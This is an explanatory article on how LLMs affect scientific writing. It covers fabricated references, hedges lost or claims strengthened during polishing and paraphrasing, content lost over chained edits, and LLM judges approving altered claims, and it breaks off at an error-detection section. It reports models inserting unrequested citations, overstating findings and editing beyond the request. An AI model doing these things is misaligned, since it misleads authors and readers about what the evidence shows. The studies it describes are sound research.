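If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider this estimate conservative, because they looked only for titles that do not exist and accepted small differences in spelling. They also counted a false reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

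False references were more common in computer science and the social sciences, in papers whose wording suggested LLM use, and in papers by one author or a small team. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers. But the false references are spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This is what we would expect if authors took some suggestions from a model and did not check them all.

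Existing checks catch few of these references. Preprint moderators at arXiv do not systematically examine reference lists, and an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions got past them. Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Google Scholar increasingly lists works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. A search result therefore no longer proves that a paper exists, and authors need to open the paper itself.

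### Why a rise does not prove the cause

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a similar audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they examined 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, a number that links it to a particular paper. When the two did not match, the software searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none contained it.

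The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the opening weeks of 2026. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works.

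The rate implied by the letter for late 2025 is roughly a twentieth of what Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central that August. The letter left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology reports. Invented papers would not normally have one, so the letter's count is a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high or too low, since it attributes the whole rise in unmatched references to fabrication, though some of the rise may come from more citations to real works that the databases lack. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its methods.

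The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. A flaw in the software is unlikely to explain this increase. About 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were real, which is roughly 360 false alarms, or 1.5 for every 10,000 papers.

Topaz and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the increase. The timing is consistent with chat models being a cause, since papers written with the first widely used ones would have reached PubMed Central from about mid-2024. But paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may also have become more active in the same years, and the set of indexed journals may have changed. Topaz and colleagues found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.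 Paper mills may well use chat models too, so the explanations overlap.

Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they compared papers as well as years. Fields with more signs of LLM use had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more such signs. These correlations don't prove that LLMs fabricated the references, because hurried authors might both use a model for their prose and carelessly copy references from elsewhere. Chat models are the most likely main cause, since they are known to fabricate references, but neither study observed how authors found their references.

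### References nobody asked for

Topaz began the audit after a reference to a nonexistent work got into one of his own papers. He told CBS News that an AI app he was using to polish the text had inserted it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). The reference went through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

This seems to conflict with one of Naser's results. When Naser put 303 questions to each of the ten models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained one. But unlike a standalone question, a manuscript has many factual sentences that end with a citation, so when a model rewrites one, a citation is a likely continuation even for a sentence that lacked one. The app may also have given the model instructions that Topaz did not see.

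Authors who ask a model for better wording have no reason to look for new references, so they are much more likely to miss a false one than authors who ask for references and know they need to check them. Comparing the reference list and in-text citations before and after the edit would reveal any additions.

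## Correcting, polishing and paraphrasing an author's text

When an author asks a chat model to improve her sentences, she supplies all the content, so the model is unlikely to invent any. The usual danger is that it changes her meaning.

Requests to edit a text range from light to heavy. Correction fixes spelling, grammar and punctuation and should change nothing else. Polishing also replaces wording that is correct but clumsy or long. Paraphrasing restates a passage in new words, perhaps so the author can reuse a description from an earlier paper, and should keep only the claim. Heavier requests let the model choose more of the words, including some that determine what the text claims.

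### One sentence, three requests

Suppose the researcher who tested phone reminders for hand washing writes English as a second language. Her discussion contains this sentence, which has three grammatical errors: "These result suggest that phone reminders may improves hand washing among nurses in the first three weeks, but we did not observed an effect in doctors." The table gives invented examples of what a model might return for each request.

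| Request | Possible answer | What changed in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | These results suggest that phone reminders may improve hand washing among nurses in the first three weeks, but we did not observe an effect in doctors. | Nothing |
| Polish | These results show that phone reminders can improve nurses' hand washing in the first three weeks, but have no effect on doctors. | "Suggest" became "show"; "may" became "can"; an effect she did not observe became an effect that does not exist |
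| Paraphrase | Phone reminders are an effective way to improve hand hygiene among nurses, but not among doctors. | The hedges and the three-week limit disappeared; hand washing became the broader "hand hygiene"; "effective" is new |

The change about doctors in the polished version is the easiest to overlook. A small study can fail to detect a real effect, so "we did not observe an effect" is a much weaker claim than "no effect". The polished sentence is also shorter and clearer than the corrected one, which gives her a reason to keep it.

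Polishing doesn't have to change the claim. "Our results suggest that phone reminders may improve nurses' hand washing in the first three weeks, but we observed no effect in doctors" is just as tidy and keeps all the author's caveats.

### What authors gain

In almost half of the 2,534 responses to a Danish survey, academics reported using LLMs to make a research article more readable, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025). Authors who write in a second language have the most to gain from this help, since they would otherwise depend on colleagues or paid editors. Holzwarth and colleagues found a higher rate of LLM use in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, which suggests that these authors also use the help more.

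Heavy use suggests that authors find the models helpful, but it does not show how much their papers improve. Romanov and Niederer describe a 2024 study by Hwang and colleagues in which LLM-written abstracts were more readable than the originals but did worse on a checklist of what an abstract should report. Those models wrote whole abstracts, and might have lost less content if they had only polished the originals. The gain in readability probably carries over to polishing, because chat models are best at fluent wording.

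### Why a small request can bring a large rewrite

A human copy editor changes only the words that need changing, whereas a chat model usually generates the whole paragraph again, one token at a time. Even a correct word is therefore kept only if the model generates it again. The author's own word is often the most likely choice, but the model may replace it where another word fits about as well.

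Vague requests make the problem worse. Romanov and Niederer criticise the prompt "improve this paragraph to sound more professional" because it does not specify what to improve or what "professional" means. Preference training may also push models towards heavier editing, because raters notice smoother prose more readily than a missing hedge.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested how far models go beyond what a human writer would change. They used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their first draft after an expert commented on it. They gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five instructions, with and without the expert's comments.

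| Name of the instruction | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay at a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The "minimal" instruction is misleadingly named because it asked for a rewrite and limited only the length. Its results show what happens when an author asks for a full rewrite. They do not show that models ignore requests for small changes, which the grammar instruction tests better.

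The researchers measured how each revision moved the essay's embedding, a vector that represents the text. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, towards a region that contained no human essays.

According to Abdulhai and colleagues, this was true even of the grammar edits. They plot the comparison with the students as arrows and give no ratio, but they report figures for the models. On one embedding model, the grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while the "minimal" rewrites shifted them by 0.240 to 0.347. Asking only for grammar edits therefore produced about a tenth to a fifth of the shift that a rewrite did.

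Some of the remaining shift came from the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording. Including the comments raised the grammar shift, measured with a second embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. An author who pastes a reviewer's comments into the chat and asks for a grammar check gives the model conflicting instructions, and it may follow both.

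Some of the grammar edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude's grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". It still concluded that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

In another essay, a student predicted that car insurance would become irrelevant. In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini weakened this to a prediction that premiums would probably change. It also added worries about hacking and lost jobs that the student had not raised, and removed her closing doubt that the cars would succeed. These examples show that such changes happen, but not how often.

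### What embeddings miss

The distance between two embeddings is good evidence that two texts differ in some way, and the shared direction of the edits shows that the models changed different essays in similar ways. But embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, as the research on idea diversity found. The models made the essays more formal, and under the "minimal" instruction they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. An essay's embedding can therefore change a lot even if its argument stays the same.

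A small distance between the original and edited text does not guarantee that the meaning is unchanged. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had LLMs make 400 scientific findings sound more or less certain with as few edits as possible, typically two to four words. Three of the researchers checked a sample and mostly agreed that the certainty had changed. Yet the median cosine similarity between the original and altered sentences was close to the maximum of 1.

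Measures applied to whole papers can also miss changes in confidence. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the evidence and scope the same, and the rewrites scored close to the maximum on two measures of preserved content. Such changes matter because the difference between "may cause" and "causes" is part of a scientific finding.

The essays also differ from scientific papers. They were opinion pieces on a two-sided question, in which students told anecdotes and addressed the reader directly. A methods section has less personal style for a model to remove and no side for it to take, so the shifts would probably be smaller there. A discussion section is more like an essay and contains many of a paper's hedges.

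### A hundred writers

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without an LLM and 55 to write with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the model, including 12 who did not use it to write at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

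An LLM judge classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people without the model. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people without the model. Essays by people who used the model only for information or advice resembled those written without it.

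The researchers randomised access to the model, but the writers decided how much to use it. People without a strong opinion on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and would have written more neutral essays anyway, so the experiment does not establish how much of the difference the model caused. Most heavy users were also drafting with the model, which is a bigger request than polishing. The satisfaction score is the most relevant result for polishing, since authors who like an edited text have little reason to compare it with their original.

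### Measuring certainty distortion

Embeddings barely register a lost hedge, so detecting one takes a different measure. Belem and colleagues built one for certainty distortion. They imagine that every text has a level of expressed certainty, c, between 0 and 1. For an original and its rewrite,

difference = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The difference is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than the original and negative when it sounds less certain. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero difference. If 27 of 100 rewrites sound more certain than their originals and 20 sound less certain, the rate is 47%. The rate does not depend on whether the claim is true, so making a true claim sound more certain than the author intended still counts as distortion.

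Scoring the certainty of each text separately did not work well, because older classifiers gave nearly the same score to an already confident sentence and to a version with "strongly" added. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 mini as a judge to compare the two texts directly. Without being told which was the original, it chose from five options, from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain, with no clear difference in the middle.

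The judge compared each pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for the first or second text. If both answers favored the same text but one did so more strongly, the researchers kept the weaker answer. If the answers favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

To test the judge, the researchers collected ratings from 129 people on 240 pairs. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The judge therefore predicts what people in general would perceive better than one person does, although a correlation of 0.47 is only moderate.

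The measure also counts slight and serious changes alike. The judge scored a rewrite that changed "may be more important" to "can matter more" at 1.5, where 2 is the maximum increase in certainty. Many authors would accept that edit. The judge gave a 2 to a rewrite of an X-ray report in which a heart that "appears top normal in size" became "a normal size", which is more worrying. The rates below show how often certainty shifted noticeably, so the share of edits that an author would reject must be lower.

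### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for containing a hedge. The models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as *The New York Times* might report it, and either paraphrased each X-ray sentence or simplified it for a patient. The prompts were short and did not mention certainty. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the sentence's certainty.

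| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

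The first column matters most to an author who is polishing a paper. Even when the models only needed to change the wording, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings. The news column is more relevant to a plain-language summary or press release. Claude and Gemini often began their news rewrites with phrases like "Scientists have discovered", which remove the original hedge. Human journalists changed the certainty of 23.9% of the same findings, although they were not given the same instructions.

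Most of the models made claims sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. With scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In the X-ray sentences, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Tentative sentences can gain more certainty than confident ones, so Belem and colleagues sorted the findings by their original certainty. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain. The tendency to make findings sound more certain is therefore not just a side effect of starting with cautious sentences.

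It is unclear why models strengthen claims. The researchers found no meaningful link between whether a model believed a claim and whether it strengthened that claim. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism in training, or preference training may have rewarded decisive answers. Earlier work on question answering gives the second explanation some support, because models began to favour confident wording after preference training. Nobody has tested this explanation on rewriting.

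The researchers then had each model keep paraphrasing its own output, for five paraphrases in total. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round. The X-ray sentences kept gaining certainty in later rounds, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the share that had become more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many hedging expressions per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more left to remove in each round. An author who asks a model to polish a text again may therefore lose hedges that survived the first polish, particularly in cautious passages.

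### Larger models and whole abstracts

The main results come from testing small, cheap models on single sentences, so a scientist who pastes a page into a leading model might expect better results. The researchers also tested larger models from three of the companies on news rewriting, and the table compares the smallest and largest model from each.

| Model | Certainty changed (%) | More certain (%) | Less certain (%) |
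|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

Claude improved considerably with size and Gemini only slightly. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of claims as often as its smallest version did, but it weakened them twice as often as it strengthened them, so a bias toward stronger claims is not inevitable. In the X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. Newer models are now available and may do better.

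Belem and colleagues also had the five original models paraphrase, simplify and summarise 500 whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, a much lower rate than for single sentences, but they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures are less reliable because the judge first had to match each claim to its counterpart in the new text, a step the researchers had not tested against human ratings. If the rate is about 20% and changes are independent, a rewritten abstract with five claims has about a two in three chance of at least one change in certainty (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67).

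### Asking the model to keep the hedges

The researchers added three instructions to the prompt, one after another, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to add unsupported content, and not to change the certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

Only the instruction about certainty corrected the models' tendency to make claims more confident. With it, they strengthened and weakened claims about equally often. But this does not help an author much, because the certainty of about 40% of the sentences still changed. Belem and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving the model examples of rewrites that keep the original certainty.

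Lowering the temperature so that the models always chose the most likely word made them distort certainty more often than at the usual setting, and most of the extra changes made claims more confident. Peters and Chin-Yee found the reverse for summaries, where a temperature of 0 greatly reduced overgeneralisation. In a paraphrase, the most likely wording may be the confident one, and some randomness may occasionally preserve a hedge.

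Published abstracts are consistent with some loss of hedging. Jang and colleagues found that hedges in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after ChatGPT's release, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3. They reason that if the field had simply become bolder, assertive words would have increased too. The effect on any one paper is small, about one fewer hedge in every 12 abstracts of 200 words. Machine learning abstracts had few hedges to begin with, so a field that hedges more could lose more.

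The best protection is to limit the request. An author who needs only grammar corrected should ask for that alone, leave reviewers' comments out of the conversation, and compare the two versions in a word processor. She should check for changes to words that set the strength of a claim, such as "may", "suggest" and "in this sample", and to any "not". Software can do part of this checking, and a person who knows the study can do it in a few minutes per page.

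Authors writing in a second language may find it harder to compare the edited text with their original. Belem and colleagues note that languages differ in how writers hedge, and they tested only English. Someone who learned English as an adult may see that "suggest" has become "indicate" without knowing whether the claim is now stronger. They can ask the model to list every verb and hedge it changed and explain how each change affects the strength of the claim. The list may be incomplete, so they still need to compare the two versions.

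## Repeated edits and automatic checks of edits

Authors often edit a paper many times. An author may ask a chat model to bring the limitations forward, then to merge two tables, then to cut 500 words, pasting in the whole manuscript each time. If the model returns the whole manuscript, it can change any sentence, including ones she checked last week, and the next request starts from the changed text. Belem and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing can gradually remove hedges, and a long series of edits can also corrupt or lose whole passages. By the tenth request, she is probably reading only the part she asked about.

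### Measuring damage over a chain of edits

Edits are hard to score automatically because there may be many good ways to reorganise a document. In 2026, Microsoft researchers avoided this problem with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that pairs every edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into a single ledger, which should match the original if both edits were correct.

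A program breaks the returned document into its parts, such as the entries in the ledger, and scores how well they match the original, from 0 to 100%. An edit and its reverse make a round trip of two interactions. Ten round trips make a chain of 20 interactions, each starting from the previous one's output, and nobody corrects the document along the way.

The benchmark covers 52 domains, from Python code and crystallography to recipes and fiction. Each of its 310 test cases uses a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words), along with related files that the model should ignore. The researchers tested 19 models from six companies. After 20 interactions, the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. GPT-4o, from late 2024, scored only 14.7%, a loss of about 85%.

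DELEGATE-52 does not test polishing, because a request such as "improve the writing style" has no exact reverse. Its edits are mostly splitting, sorting, merging and reformatting, which is closer to reorganising a paper than to rewording it. The scores may also overstate the models' reliability, because the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. But writers usually check their text between edits, which the benchmark does not allow. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls it a stress test and points out that commercial products can reduce the losses by adding verification steps, but does not measure by how much.

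### Even losses and sudden ones

If a model lost the same share of a document at every interaction, the share it kept each time, k, would satisfy

k^20 = 0.75, so k = 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.986

If a document lost about 1.4% of its content in each interaction, it would have lost about 25% after 20 interactions. In a 5,000-word paper, the first edit would remove about 70 words, spread thinly enough to overlook.

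The losses in DELEGATE-52 were uneven. The researchers counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. The table shows how many chains had at least one critical failure and how much of each model's total loss these failures caused.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
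| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 95.4% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Critical failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points per chain, but only 38.1% of its chains had any. The affected chains must therefore have lost about 50 points each on average (19.2 ÷ 0.381), although later edits sometimes recovered a little. Few documents lost close to the average of 25%, since many stayed nearly intact while others lost about half their content.

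Spot checks are poor at catching errors like these. If failures are independent, a 38.1% chance of failure over ten round trips means about a 5% chance per round trip. At that rate, an author would see five clean round trips in a row almost four times in five, so a good record is weak evidence that the next edit will be clean.

A document's length is not a reliable warning of errors either. The weakest models lost content mainly by deleting it, which shortens a document noticeably. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, deletion accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

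### What made the losses larger

To test the effect of length, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to make the same edits to documents of six sizes. The scores below are the percentages of the original content that survived.

| Length in tokens | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
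| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

After one round trip, scores show no steady trend with document length. After ten, longer documents score much lower, and a full research paper is about 10,000 tokens long. The test covered only one model and five kinds of list-like document, including calendars and spreadsheets, so the exact figures may not apply to papers.

The type of document also mattered. Python code lost less than 1% on average over the whole chain, according to Microsoft. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering files kept 97.3% of their content and everyday documents such as recipes kept 89.9%. The science files were things like molecular structures, not papers. Across all domains, the model did better with repetitive, heavily formatted text than with ordinary prose. The difference was modest, but it suggests that the body of a paper is more at risk than its reference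 list.

Four OpenAI models all lost more content when they could read and overwrite files and run Python than when they had no tools. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without them, and GPT-4.1 at 40.4% and 49.5%. One of the tools replaced a whole file with new text, so a model that used it still had to regenerate all the text that was meant to stay the same. Microsoft says that this simple setup does not represent products built for a particular job.

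Irrelevant files in the conversation lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one edit and its reverse ten times, but only 66.9% when the edits varied. A typical revision mixes cuts, moves and reformatting, so it is closer to the varied edits.

Nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the leading models of late 2026 probably lose less content. Chained edits were still a problem in August 2026, when *MT-Web2Code* (2026) had 13 coding agents modify web pages over several turns. The agents did about equally well at every turn when each turn started from a correct page, but their results worsened when each turn started from their own previous output.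 An author who corrects each version before making the next request gives the model a correct starting point every time.

### Can a second model certify an edit?

Rereading a whole paper after every edit is tedious, so an author might ask another model to confirm that nothing else has changed. The DELEGATE-52 study tested a similar check by comparing GPT-5.4's ratings of the returned documents with scores computed by a program. The correlation was 0.63 overall but 0.47 for documents close to their original length, where missing sections could not reveal the damage. LLM judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

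Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested the idea on single words by planting one change in each of 80 short passages. One passage described a mineral "holding roughly 1.5 percent water by weight", and the edit changed this to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49% would fit the original but contradict the edit. Other changes turned "some streams" into "all streams" or "often" into "always".

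Each altered passage came in two versions. The bare version was the original with only the planted change. For the reworded version, an LLM rewrote every sentence except the altered one, which it had to copy exactly. Four models then judged whether each version kept the meaning of the original. They judged the reworded versions a second time with a checklist, under instructions to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency word, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the general meaning matched.

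Every altered passage should have failed. The table shows the percentage that each model wrongly approved.

| Judge | Bare change | Reworded passage | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Rewording the surrounding text raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points among passages that had a usable verdict both with and without the rewording. Rewording makes the altered word one of dozens of differences from the original, most of them harmless, instead of the only one.

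Sometimes a judge noticed the change and approved it anyway. One passage said that people often confuse familiarity with understanding, and the planted change turned "often" into "always". DeepSeek rejected the passage when that was the only change but accepted a reworded version, calling the change minor. It rejected the reworded version when given the checklist. Such cases were probably a minority, since only 26 of the 166 explanations for false approvals of reworded passages contained both the old and the new word.

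Approval from such a judge can provide little assurance that an edit preserved the original claims. Suppose a model rewords 100 passages and alters a claim in 20 of them, and a judge approves all 80 sound passages. A judge with Gemma's 79% error rate would also approve about 16 of the altered ones, so 17% of the approved passages would contain an altered claim, compared with 20% before the check. With Qwen's 35% error rate, the figure would be 8%.

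The audit does not show how many sound edits the checklist would reject, although the checklist looks like an easy remedy. The only harmless edit in the test was a change to a heading, so no judge had to recognise a good paraphrase. A judge that accepted heading changes but rejected all other rewording would have got a perfect score. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed, which suggests that it may be too strict.

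Kaliutau states other limits. The altered sentence was held constant but the text around it was not, and a review of 24 reworded passages found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of them. The false approvals are therefore at least as serious as they look, but a judge using the checklist may have rejected some passages for a reason other than the planted change. The study used one rewriter, one family of prompts and passages chosen by a single annotator, and it was designed as a hard test, not to estimate how often editors make such changes. Only three of the eight comparisons met the study's own standards for completeness and controls, although the missing answers could not have reversed the direction of any result. None of the four judges was among the leading models, which might do better.

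### Checks an author can make

The most direct check is a word-by-word comparison, which most word processors can make. It marks every difference between the two versions, including a "may" that has become "can". A grammar correction produces few marks, so the author can look at each one. The comparison is much less useful for a rewrite. In Kaliutau's reworded passages, typically only 19% of the text outside the altered sentence still matched the original, so most of the passage would be marked. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, describes software that instead aligns phrases by meaning and shows which one replaced which. No study seems to have measured how many altered claims authors catch with either method.

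Editing one passage at a time leaves less text to compare with the original. The author can still give the model the whole paper for context. If she asks for only the edited passage and pastes it in herself, the rest of the paper cannot change. Evidence from programming suggests that such limits are needed. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), leading models asked to fix a bug often changed far more code than necessary. GPT-5.5 made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

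*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) applied the limit to papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The program lets a model replace at most 40 consecutive lines and accepts the change only if the document still compiles, every citation is already known and every number appears in the experimental log. In 192 tests on short mock articles with planted faults, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus wrote 144 acceptable changes. In the other 48, it tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the program does not allow. No accepted change contained an invented citation or unsupported number, but 8 of the 144 altered or removed a sentence unrelated to the fault.

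The study also compared this method with rewriting whole sections, which altered the unrelated sentence every time. Yang scripted the rewrites to make that change, so the comparison does not measure how often models make such changes. Yang also works on the product that uses the program.

Locking numbers does not prevent every change in meaning. If a model swapped a method's accuracy with that of the baseline, both numbers would still be in the log. A number lock also doesn't protect words such as "roughly" or "may". *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which two models rewrote cautious, invented paragraphs to be "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Without restrictions, they overstated the evidence in all 45 cases. With rules against unsupported claims, one model still removed 29 hedges and the other 11, often without adding a number or comparison that a simple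 check would detect.

An author can lock a whole sentence by telling the model to copy it exactly and then searching for it in the result. Gemma copied the sentence exactly in all 80 of Kaliutau's passages. But the sentences around it can still change its meaning. In one reworded passage, the sentence after a claim about what "always" happens gave an exception to it. Locking therefore works best for a few sentences that state the main findings, and the author should reread the text on either side of them. The researcher with the hand-washing study might lock the sentence reporting that no effect was observed in doctors. She might also list her sample sizes and words such as "may" and "first three weeks", and search for them after every edit.

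A second model can still help by flagging possible errors. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes a procedure for polishing papers in which a checker compares each changed paragraph with the original and rejects any change to a hedge, number, citation or the scope of a claim. A model from a different company repeats the check without seeing the first verdict. An author can do much the same by hand by pasting the old and new versions of one paragraph at a time into a model, with a checklist like Kaliutau's.

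## Finding errors in a draft

A model checking a draft for mistakes has only the draft to work from, whereas a model checking an edit can compare two versions of the text. It returns a list of comments, which might say that a table's total doesn't match its rows, that the conclusion goes further than the results, or that a cited study doesn't support a sentence. Some of these comments will be wrong, and the author can't tell from the list which mistakes the model missed.

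Researchers can measure how many factual errors a model finds, because they can check whether a table's total matches its rows without the kind of judgement needed to decide whether a paper is important.

### How researchers test error detection

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains, so researchers test models by planting a few errors in a real paper. They record each change and compare the model's comments with that list.

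detection rate = planted errors the model reports ÷ all planted errors

If a researcher plants ten errors in a paper and the model reports six of them, the detection rate is 60%. A model could reach 100% by objecting to every sentence, so a good test also counts false positives. The researcher counts these by giving the model the paper without the planted errors and checking whether each comment is correct.

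false-positive rate = false comments ÷ all comments on clean copies

If the model makes 20 comments on a clean copy and two are false, its false-comment rate is 10%. A clean copy may still contain its authors' own mistakes, so a comment on it isn't automatically false.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They chose 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all posted too recently for the models to have seen them in training. They used an LLM to plant 357 errors of four types at three levels of severity. The table gives an example of each from the astrophysics papers.

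| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited value of 14.3% became 16.5% | Something "observed" in a cited paper became "predicted" by simulations | A cited upper limit became a lower limit |
| Number | 0.34 became 0.35 in the abstract only | A 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours to 4 minutes became 13 hours to 6 minutes | 14 galaxies became 140 |
| Mathematics | A plus sign in a minor term became a minus | A sum became a product | A standard formula gained a square root |
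| General | "Effect" became "affect" | An "expanding phase" became a "contracting phase" | The abstract contradicted a result in the body |

Each system reviewed a clean copy of every paper and three altered copies, which usually contained one error of each type. Three LLM judges from different companies then voted on whether a review had identified each error. For one paper, a member of the team made the same decisions without seeing the votes and agreed with the judges in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges counted an error as found when the human did not, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

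### How many errors the models found

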